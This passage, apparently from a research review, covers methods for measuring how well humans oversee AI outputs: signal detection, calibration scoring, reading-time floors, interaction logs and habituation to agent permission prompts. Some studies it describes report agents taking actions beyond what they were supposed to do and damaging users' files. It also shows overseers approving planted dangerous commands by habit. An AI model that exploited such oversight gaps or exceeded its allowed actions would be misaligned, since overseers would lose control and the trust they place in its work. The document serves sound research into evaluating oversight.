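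A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme, not an AI error, so the lower criterion doesn't mean that people accepted more of the AI's mistakes. It is also unclear whether the shift was harmful, because people began very reluctant to say that a theme was present (a baseline criterion of about 1.16) and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller worry about a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to declare a match and so accuses more innocent people. The shift would matter a great deal in that case, and comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed it. Each person made only 20 judgements, ten of them in training, so the experiment might also have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

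*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shift, but its overseers were five language models, not people. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The researchers kept the recommendation and the customer reviews the same and varied the trace, from none to a long account claiming to have verified each requirement. In trials where the reviews did not name the restaurant, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80% with no trace to 70% with the longest. It fell because they rejected more correct recommendations, with their false alarm rate rising from 39% to 60%. They caught 99% of the wrong recommendations without a trace and all of them with the longest. Their criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, and d′ hardly changed.

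With half the recommendations wrong, Chen and colleagues calculated that a detailed trace would be worth having only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one recommendation in ten were wrong and the overseers behaved the same way, the figure would be about 135. The stable d′ is less informative than it looks, because the overseers caught every error when they saw the more detailed traces, so its value for those traces depends on the correction for extreme rates. Since they caught every error, and the review that exposed the mistake was always on the screen, the study can't show whether a long trace would hide a subtler error.

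### How much a few errors can show

Tests often include few errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people each judged 15 answers from a language model, seven of which contained planted errors. Each flawed answer a person misses therefore lowers their hit rate by 14 percentage points.

An overseer who catches all 20 seeded errors in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Someone who misses 14% of errors has a 0.86 chance of catching each one, so their chance of catching all 20 is 0.86^20, or about 0.05. In general, the upper limit on the miss rate after *n* errors and no misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. With one miss in 20, the upper limit is 22%.

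Peh and colleagues use this calculation to put an upper limit on how often an AI could pass their exam questions without help from the candidate. If the AI fails a question five times out of five, that only rules out pass rates above 45%. It takes 29 failures in a row to rule out pass rates above 10%, and 59 to rule out pass rates above 5%. By the same formula, a company that wanted to show that its overseers miss fewer than 1% of errors would need them to catch 299 in a row.

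The comparison between interfaces is also uncertain. With 40 errors each, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 45–74% for A and 65–90% for B. The difference in d′ is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be chance and is very weak evidence that A's users discriminate better. The difference in c is 0.67, nearly four times its standard error, which is good evidence that B's users object more readily.

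These figures treat the 200 judgements as independent. They would not be independent if ten people had each judged the same 20 outputs, because one unusually obscure error would produce ten misses. Adding participants would give a better estimate of how people handle those 20 outputs, but would provide little information about other outputs. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgements of only 19 tasks, so they calculated their uncertainty by task and repeated the analysis leaving out one task at a time to check that no single task accounted for the result.

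Pooling everyone's answers before calculating d′ can also make d′ too low. For example, suppose two overseers each have a d′ of 2, but one rarely objects (c = 1) and the other often does (c = −1). Their average hit rate is 74% and their average false alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of 1.28, well below the true value for either of them. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and criteria.

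A test can also have too few false alarms. When sensitivity falls, hits go down and false alarms go up, whereas both go down when people become more reluctant to object. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers use this difference to tell the two apart, and that the method fails if false alarms are near zero from the start, because they have no room to fall. Many studies of people monitoring for rare events have this weakness. An oversight study in which almost nobody objects to correct work would have it too. If overseers caught fewer errors in the second hour, researchers could not tell whether they were noticing fewer errors or had become more reluctant to report them.

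### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful, and yes-or-no answers cannot test it. Some AI errors are glaring and others nearly invisible, so the evidence from wrong outputs probably varies more than the evidence from correct ones. If it varied about 1.3 times as much, interfaces A and B would have the same underlying sensitivity, and the gap between the d′ values of 1.53 and 1.37 would come entirely from the formula's assumption of equal width.

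Researchers can check this by asking for a graded answer, such as a rating from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong". They calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each cut-off on the scale, then plot one against the other to get a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under it measures sensitivity without assuming that the two curves are equally wide.

The theory also assumes that evidence comes in degrees and that the criterion stays fixed. Landy cites experiments in which people's criterion drifted within a single block of trials, and describes rival *threshold models*, in which a person either detects something or does not. Some checking surely works this way. For example, an overseer will see that a fare is wrong if they open the airline's website, but can otherwise only guess.

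The choice of model can change the conclusion. The simplest threshold model assumes that people never detect an error that isn't there, so every false alarm is a guess, and that they guess just as often when they fail to detect a real error. Under this model, interface A's users detected 56% of the errors and B's users detected 71%, so B helps people find errors. Under signal detection theory, B's users had more hits because they were readier to object. Verdicts alone can't show which model is right.

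With long outputs, it is not even obvious what to count. If a ten-page report contains three errors, a reader who rejects it after noticing only the least important one scores a hit, the same as a reader who found all three. Peh and colleagues instead score each statement, so flagging a false statement is a hit and flagging a true one is a false alarm. That works if the researchers have divided up the text in advance. If readers can mark any passage, there is no fixed number of correct passages from which to calculate a false alarm rate. The judgements also affect each other, since a reader who has found one error may search harder for more, or may stop.

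Radiologists have the same problem with X-rays that show several growths, and use a method called *free-response* scoring. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that this method plots the share of all growths that the reader located against the average number of false marks per image. Images with many growths therefore count for more than images with one. A weighted version corrects this by giving every patient the same total weight. Researchers could apply either version to a long report or an agent's trace, with errors in place of growths.

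### Asking where the error is and why it is wrong

A person can flag a wrong output without having noticed what is wrong with it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, the planted errors were all in the final conclusion and the reasoning before it was sound, but participants judged the output as a whole. Someone who rejected an output because they objected to a sound reasoning step would still have given the correct verdict.

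Mammography researchers routinely measure these abilities separately. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* defines *case sensitivity* as the share of cancer cases that a reader marks as suspicious, and *location sensitivity* as the share of cancers marked in the right place. The two can differ widely. In one condition of *Finding cancer in mammograms*, people saw images of dense breasts for a quarter of a second. When they correctly said that a mass was present, they put it in the right place only 11% of the time. Under a more lenient definition of the right place, the figure was 20%, against 9% expected by chance. An overseer reading a trace has much more time, but may similarly sense that something is wrong without being able to find it.

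The scores can also respond differently to the same change. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists read images with no limit on how many patients they could call back for further tests, and then with limits of 15% and 10%. The limits significantly changed case sensitivity, but not the share of individual lesions radiologists located.

Chen and colleagues counted a *right-reason hit* when an overseer rejected a wrong recommendation and named the requirement it broke. 98% of the hits qualified, so the high detection rate did not come just from rejecting nearly everything. However, naming the requirement was fairly easy because there were only a few to choose from.

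A right-reason score would help answer the question that the verdicts left open about the two interfaces. If B's users could identify the real error in 29 of their 32 hits and A's users in 22 of their 24, B would have helped people find more errors, whatever the interfaces' d′ values. If B's users could identify it in only 22 of their 32, B's extra hits would be little more than luck.

A stricter score also has drawbacks. Asking people to locate every error prompts them to search closely, which they might not do at work, and asking for an explanation favours people who write easily. An overseer who can't say what is wrong may still be right to stop an agent and ask someone else to look. A study can record the verdict first and then ask for the location and the reason, so that overseers who correctly suspect an error but can't explain it get credit for detecting it but not for diagnosing it.

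## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Many oversight studies ask people how sure they are of their verdicts. If people are less sure when they are wrong, an organisation could use their answers to decide which verdicts a second person should check. But people are often at least as sure when they are wrong, and several common ways of scoring confidence can hide this.

### Three kinds of confidence

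Suppose an agent books a hotel and reports that it is 95% sure the dates are right (the AI's *stated confidence*). The overseer believes that this agent gets about four bookings in five right (their *confidence in the AI*). This time they see the wrong month in the confirmation email and reject the booking with 99% confidence (their *confidence in their own verdict*). The question "How confident are you in this result?" does not distinguish between these. The overseer could answer "not at all", meaning the booking, or "very", meaning the decision to reject it.

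Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are You Really Sure?* that people may accept a wrong suggestion because they trust the AI too much or because they trust themselves too little. What a company should do about these mistakes depends on the cause.

People's confidence in an AI can also have little to do with its record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who never learned the right answers were as likely to be persuaded by a language model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. An AI's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Learning to Trust* (2026) used an AI that was right half the time, and varied whether its stated confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed. Participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

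The AI's confidence may influence an overseer's self-confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, stayed there after the AI was gone, and became less well calibrated for most users. However, Ma and colleagues found no significant change in calibration when they displayed the AI's confidence.

### Four measures and a worked example

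Suppose an overseer gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence. Seven of the first ten are right, and six of the second ten are right.

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 75% minus 65%, or 10 percentage points. A negative figure means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. If eight of the 60% verdicts had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both have been 75%, giving an overconfidence of zero, even though the overseer was 20 points underconfident in that group and 20 points overconfident in the other.

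*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents this cancelling by ignoring the direction of each gap. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of verdicts in group *k* and *N* is the total. In the example this is ½ × |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10.

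Expected calibration error (ECE) is unreliable with so few verdicts, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person who gave ten verdicts at each of these confidence levels would have an average ECE of about 0.095, so a score of 0.10 is little evidence of miscalibration.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

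[7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)² + 6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 4 × (0.6 − 0)²] / 20 = 0.245

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so this overseer's numbers are barely more useful than that. A standard formula splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is calculated like ECE but with squared gaps, and here it is 0.02. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the confidence levels, and is only 0.0025. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The overseer would have scored better by reporting 65% confidence every time, because that would have removed the calibration error and lost very little resolution.

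The last measure is the area under the ROC curve, or *AUROC*. For confidence, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 13 right verdicts and seven wrong ones in the example make 91 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 28 pairs, the two are tied in 45, and the wrong verdict has higher confidence in 18. The AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

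Confidence can discriminate well between correct and incorrect answers and still be poorly calibrated. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-3.5, an older language model whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was informative (AUROC 0.778) but still too high. Poor calibration is less of a problem than poor discrimination, because a reader who knows the model is overconfident can adjust for it.

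### Perfect calibration and no errors caught

An overseer can be well calibrated without checking anything. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and an overseer who knows this rate approves them all with 90% confidence. The overseer is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors. A colleague reviews the same outputs, catches six of the ten errors, raises six false alarms and also reports 90% confidence every time. The colleague's verdicts are also right 90 times out of 100, so both reviewers are equally well calibrated.

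| | Approves everything | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts right | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors caught | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average confidence on wrong outputs | 90% | 90% |

All the confidence measures are the same for both people, and the Brier score looks far better than the 0.245 in the earlier example. The two people differ on the ten wrong outputs, where both were 90% confident but one was never right and the other was right six times. Studies therefore need to report confidence on the wrong outputs separately, next to the detection rate.

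The separate figure shows whether confidence would have given any warning of the errors. A company that rechecked every verdict with less than 80% confidence would have rechecked none of these verdicts. The figure is not a fair test of calibration by itself, because overseers don't know in advance which outputs are wrong, and even a sensible person who misses a well-hidden error will look overconfident on it.

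Researchers can also convert each answer into a probability that the output is wrong. Approving with 90% confidence becomes 10%, and rejecting with 90% confidence becomes 90%. An AUROC calculated from these probabilities measures sensitivity. It is 0.5 for the person who approves everything and 0.77 for the colleague. *EduPanel* reports this kind of AUROC, coincidentally also 0.77, from experts' ratings of their agreement with 26 planted errors and 80 correct AI scores. This shows that the experts could detect errors, but not that they knew which of their own verdicts to doubt. Papers use "AUROC" for both measures, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

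### Why ratings are not probabilities

Many studies ask for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a percentage, but a rating of 4 does not mean 80%. One person may use it for "almost certain" and another for "probably", and the step from 4 to 5 may be bigger than from 3 to 4. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, so the lowest rating should perhaps stand for 50%, but participants may not use it that way. *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* cautions that the units of such a relative scale do not indicate overconfidence or underconfidence. Without assuming what each rating means, researchers cannot calculate ECE, a Brier score or overconfidence in percentage points.

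When confidence is rated on an ordered scale, researchers can calculate the AUROC, which needs only the order of the ratings. They can also report how often people were right at each rating, or compare average ratings for right and wrong verdicts, though averaging treats the steps between ratings as equal. A statistical model for ordered categories avoids that assumption. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used such a model to test whether explanations made language-model judges more confident even when the judges were wrong. The method would work equally well for people.

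Differences in how people use the confidence scale can distort pooled results. Suppose one person always answers 5 and is right 60% of the time, while another always answers 3 and is right 90% of the time. Neither person's ratings distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, so each has an AUROC of 0.5. Pooling 100 verdicts from each gives an AUROC of 0.30, as if people were more confident when they were wrong. Calculating the AUROC for each person first avoids this.

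Task difficulty also affects measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 such measures and found that the AUROC and the other simple measures all rose substantially as the task became easier. An interface that made errors easier to see would therefore probably raise the AUROC of confidence, even if people had become no better at judging their own reliability. One remedy is to divide *meta-d′*, the value of d′ that best fits a person's confidence ratings, by the d′ from their verdicts. Rahnev found that this ratio removed most of the effect of difficulty, with a slight overcorrection.

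All of these measures need a lot of data. Rahnev calculated them separately from the odd and even trials to see whether people scored similarly on both halves. The average correlation was 0.86 with 100 trials per person but 0.42 with 50. Oversight studies often collect far fewer trials. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), each participant completed four tasks, so the researchers had to combine answers from different people. In one study, confidence tracked accuracy less closely among people who had asked for AI advice, but in another, seeing the advice made no difference.

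### The experiment with 86 programmers

An *assertion* is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. Programmers can ask an AI to write assertions describing what a program should do, then review those instead of the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could review such assertions.

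Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion written by a language model. They had to assume that the function was correct, decide whether the assertion was too, and rate their confidence from 0 to 5. The functions came from a pool of 26, each with one correct and one faulty assertion. The faults were the language model's own mistakes. For example, one function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. Its faulty assertion could wrongly require duplicates if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

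Overall, programmers accurately judged 49.0% of the faulty assertions and 73.9% of the correct ones. The false alarm rate was therefore 26%, and the two rates together give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. Programmers did only slightly better than guessing and were somewhat reluctant to call an assertion faulty. Their experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models did not predict their accuracy.

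Participants' confidence barely indicated whether their verdicts were right. Average ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.14 across right and wrong verdicts on correct and faulty assertions. Response times differed more, averaging 123 seconds when participants caught a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

How far the programmers were "overconfident", as the title puts it, depends on how one reads the 0-to-5 confidence scale. A rating of 4 means 80% if 0 means no chance of being right, or 90% if 0 means a pure guess. With equal numbers of correct and faulty assertions, about 61% of verdicts would be right, which makes programmers overconfident by roughly 19 or 29 points. The exact gap is uncertain, but 4 out of 5 seems too high on any sensible reading for verdicts on faulty assertions, which were right only half the time.

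The experiment's original purpose was to test explanations. Most assertions came with a plain-English comment, which could match the assertion exactly, add a requirement, omit one, or add one and omit another. Contrary to Kaufman and colleagues' prediction, the comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly.

Accuracy was 54.3% with comments that left out a requirement and 62.7% with no comment, though the statistically significant difference was between incomplete and exact comments (*p* = 0.037). Confidence was higher with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99, *p* = 0.005). A comment that omits a condition is simpler than the code, which may make the code seem easier to understand than it is. Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the accuracy result is less secure than the confidence result.

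In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did well when they could compare the description and the assertion clause by clause, for example when the assertion plainly lacked a requirement that all inputs be whole numbers. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 responses, and seven of those were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

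The functions were short and the assertions came from older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current coding agents. Half of the assertions were faulty, and the prevalence effect could lower the detection rate where faults are rarer.

### Training people to be better calibrated

Several experiments have improved people's calibration, but whether this helps them notice errors is much less clear. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first made 100 practice judgements, seeing the right answer after each. They then made 100 more, and after each one saw the prediction of an AI that was about 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly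 close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's classification. Finally, all three groups made judgements without the AI.

Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with the calibration part of its Brier score falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them. Resolution did not clearly improve more in the cautious group than in the others. That group seems to have become less certain in general without learning which cells were hard. The experiment tested participants in the same session, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

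Feedback on answers can have a similarly limited effect. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. Feedback reduced their biases but did not improve their ability to do the task or to tell their right answers from wrong ones. Feedback on the confidence ratings themselves may do more. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* found that such feedback improved how well people's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers, relative to their ability at the task. Simulations showed that a general rise in confidence could not explain this result, although such a rise would have improved a calibration score.

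People's confidence can also become more accurate without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants underestimated themselves less by the end than at the start, even in the group that received no feedback. Researchers who compare people before and after training without a control group could easily mistake an effect of practice for an effect of the training.

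Ma and colleagues came closest to testing error detection. They first asked 241 people to predict other people's incomes without AI and compared three ways of helping them match their confidence to their accuracy. One group thought of reasons why their prediction might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third completed a practice session in which they received feedback after each prediction on whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been appropriate, then saw a chart of their calibration. All three groups were more accurate than a control group, but only thinking of reasons and the feedback session reduced expected calibration error (ECE). The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members considered their confidence more appropriate than people in those two groups considered theirs.

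Ma and colleagues then had another 117 people work with an AI that was 75% accurate, after giving about half of them the feedback session. Everyone made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence, and made a final decision. The trained participants were better calibrated, rejected fewer of the AI's correct predictions, and were more accurate, partly because their own first predictions were better. But they did not miss significantly fewer of the AI's errors, as measured by how often they followed its wrong predictions.

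When the trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident. This worked when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. When the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, they made more errors than people without the training.

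## Time, effort and interaction logs as evidence of checking

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have noticed an error, so researchers also record what people do. These records don't depend on people judging their own work, and software can collect them without interrupting anyone. Sometimes they also contain information that confidence ratings lack. In the experiment on Python assertions, for example, programmers took longer over the faulty assertions they caught than over the faulty ones they accepted. But careful checking is only one of several possible explanations for almost any recorded action.

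### What software and sensors can record

An interface can log times, clicks and edits by itself, but bodily measures need extra equipment. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded programmers' brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart-rate variability. They also collected ratings on the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about six aspects of workload, such as mental demand and frustration.

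| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Whether a response came in time, or too soon for full reading | What the person was doing meanwhile |
| Time on each item | How long each item was on the screen | Whether the person was looking at it |
| Sources opened | Which evidence the person had a chance to see | Whether they read or understood it |
| Tests run | Which conditions the person tried | Whether those tests could expose the error |
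| Edits | What the person changed | Whether they had noticed an error |
| Approval rate | How often the person objects | Whether the objections and approvals are right |
| Keystrokes and clicks | That someone was active | Reading and thinking, which need no keys |
| Gaze | Which parts of the screen the person never looked at | What they made of the rest |
| Heart rate | Changes in bodily arousal | Whether effort, stress or something else caused them |
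| NASA-TLX ratings | How demanding the work felt | How well the person checked |

Most of these records are better evidence that someone didn't check than that they did. *Cognitive Load. The Hidden Cost of Moving Fast with AI*, a newsletter from the research lab flowlabs, mentions an eye-tracking experiment in which developers never looked at half of the AI's code suggestions, but it gives few details. The developers can't have checked the suggestions they never saw, but eye tracking could show only that they looked at the rest, not that they checked them.

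### The reading-time floor

At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for an adult, a 300-word explanation takes 75 seconds to read. An overseer who approves it after six seconds would have had to read 3,000 words a minute to finish it, so they did not read all of it. Approval after 75 seconds does not prove that the overseer read the explanation, because they may have spent some of that time answering a message.

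The same calculation works for a batch. Someone who approves 100 such explanations in an hour has had time for 14,400 of the 30,000 words, so they read at most 48% of the text at that speed. Some people read faster, and a cautious analyst would use a speed that hardly anyone exceeds. Even at 480 words a minute, the floor for one explanation is over 37 seconds. (Listening through a screen reader needs a separate floor.)

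Timing also has to begin when the text starts to appear. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word and timing began only when they were complete. A participant could have read nearly all of an explanation by then, so a short response time would not show that they had skipped it.

People who don't read everything may still reach the right verdict. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To test attention, they hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the incorrect option. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% failed the test. Yet accuracy across the study rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3%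 afterwards.

Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well for it to show who was taking the task seriously. They thought participants had learned something useful at a glance. That may be true, but the AI was right 73% of the time, so participants could have done as well by accepting every suggestion unread. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that they could tell when the AI was wrong.

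### Why slow does not mean careful

Slower verdicts can be more or less accurate than faster ones. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, people correctly judged whether content was true 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% of the time when they were faster. In the dropout experiment, final decisions were right 75.1% of the time when made in under two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds.

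Slower answers can be less accurate partly because hard items take longer. Suppose people judge an easy output correctly 90% of the time after 10 seconds and 95% after 20, and a hard output 50% of the time after 40 seconds and 60% after a minute. Extra time helps with both, but pooling the answers makes it look harmful. This may have happened in the dropout experiment, where people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. The quick decisions probably included many easy cases.

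A fast response can also come from an expert who recognises a bad suggestion at once, and a slow one from someone who is confused. Response times also depend on the interface. Spillner and colleagues found that people took about four times as long when the AI's suggestion came with a written explanation as without one. Benk and Miller's hypothesis-driven design slowed people down without significantly improving their sensitivity.

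An essay-writing experiment shows that elapsed time reveals little about engagement. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) gave some people a chatbot that would write text for them only after their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For a comparison group, the chatbot unlocked this feature after the same delays, whatever the person had written. Of the 60 people in that group for whom the feature unlocked, 38 had not met the requirement by then, including 16 who had written nothing.

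Participants then checked eight AI-generated passages for errors without AI help. The group whose access had depended on their own writing finished faster than the comparison group and identified errors about equally well. An analyst who treated time as a measure of care would have ranked the faster group lower.

Response time sometimes mostly reflects how long a submission waited, not how carefully it was checked. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* took a median of 3.9 hours to respond to AI-written code in the first half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the second half, when they also approved more. The paper suggests that they had a growing backlog or put routine submissions off until later.

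A subtler error comes from counting repair time as checking time. Suppose two people each read an agent's code for 40 seconds. One misses a bug and accepts the code, while the other finds the bug and spends 80 seconds fixing it. The log shows 40 seconds for the first person and 120 for the second, though both checked for equally long. A manager who saw only these totals might wrongly conclude that people should spend two minutes checking. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives a similar warning about an experiment in which people could move a slider to revise their beliefs after seeing an AI's recommendation. Longer response times went with larger revisions, partly because people who decided to revise then had to choose how far to move the slider.

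### Tab presses and planted suggestions

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested several log measures against planted suggestions in a first-year Java course. Students used Clover, a tool built for the study that suggests one line of code at a time. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion, type it out themselves, or ignore it. Occasionally Clover made a suggestion that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as subtracting one from a counter that should go up. Students who accepted it without immediately changing it failed this *attention check*.

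The analysis covered 55 students working on one problem for up to an hour. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail more of the attention checks (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect relationship). The correlation was much weaker for *dwell time*, the time between a suggestion appearing and the student's first action. Students with longer average dwell times tended to fail somewhat fewer checks (−0.26), but this could be chance in a group this small.

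The 0.73 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because accepting a planted suggestion also counts as an acceptance. If one student accepted every suggestion and another ignored them all, the first would fail every check and the second would pass every check. Acceptance would predict failure perfectly, even though neither student could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The correlation may largely reflect how readily students accept suggestions (their criterion) rather than how well they tell good ones from bad (their sensitivity). A better measure of attention would compare each student's acceptance rates for planted and ordinary suggestions.

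None of the logged behaviours was strongly related to how many of the problem's 26 tests a student's program passed. Running the code more often had the strongest positive correlation, at 0.26. Longer dwell times correlated with slightly worse performance (−0.17), although the paper's discussion describes the relationship as slightly positive. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

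The logs also show why it is hard to classify a suggestion as "accepted". On 71 occasions students typed out a suggestion instead of pressing Tab, and on 53 of those they changed it immediately afterwards. Logging only the acceptance would have missed these changes.

### Effort and the burden of checking

Other researchers combine several traces of behaviour into one score. In *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people worked on three Python tasks. They used the same language model through inline suggestions, a chat window or structured prompts, and also worked without AI. According to a review on the website CHI 2026 map, AI help reduced workload and made the work faster and more correct.

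Fan and colleagues also combined the number of failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of code rewritten, pauses, and switches between activities into an index of *verification load*. Stress and fatigue rose over the three tasks, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. AI help can therefore make a task easier while leaving people with tiring checks and repairs.

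Failed runs and long pauses can come from careful testing, but also from bad code or confusion, so a high verification load is not evidence of good checking. Tired people may also pause more, so fatigue could raise the load index as well as result from a high load. An oversight study would need to report the load alongside the detection rate, because the best interface would help people catch more errors with less load.

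Asking people how hard they worked can miss some of their effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short Java programs with and without an AI chatbot. A small motor on each student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button on one finger in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. The students' reactions were 11.2% slower with the AI, but their own ratings of workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not change. Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when nobody had the AI.

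White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. That effort may not have gone into checking, because reading a chatbot's answers and moving between windows also take attention. Quiz scores were high in both conditions, with no evidence that the AI improved understanding. Students could not easily press the finger button while typing, so the researchers removed the typing periods. Including them would have raised the apparent effect to 13.5%.

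### Approving by habit

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous.

Responses to planted requests are much better evidence of checking than time, effort or interaction logs. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

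Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been quick approvers from the start, in which case habituation would explain only part of the drop. The company does not report how often testers rejected safe commands. If they did so 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of any kind, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning that they had some ability to recognise danger but were extremely reluctant to object.

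Surveys suggest that many people know they have stopped looking closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

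Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. When they could set standing rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask", though they were evidently not always ready to check what they were asked about.

Reading an agent's request may not help if the request leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems agents had caused with people's files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, and an overseer could spend a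 minute reading the request without learning what the script does.

*Habituation at the Gate* also reports evidence of habituation over months. As reviewers gained experience with AI-written code, their comments on it fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. The paper interprets this as a sign of less inspection. But reviewers presumably comment mainly to ask for changes, so more approvals would mean fewer comments even if they read the code just as closely.

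### Better ways to use times and logs

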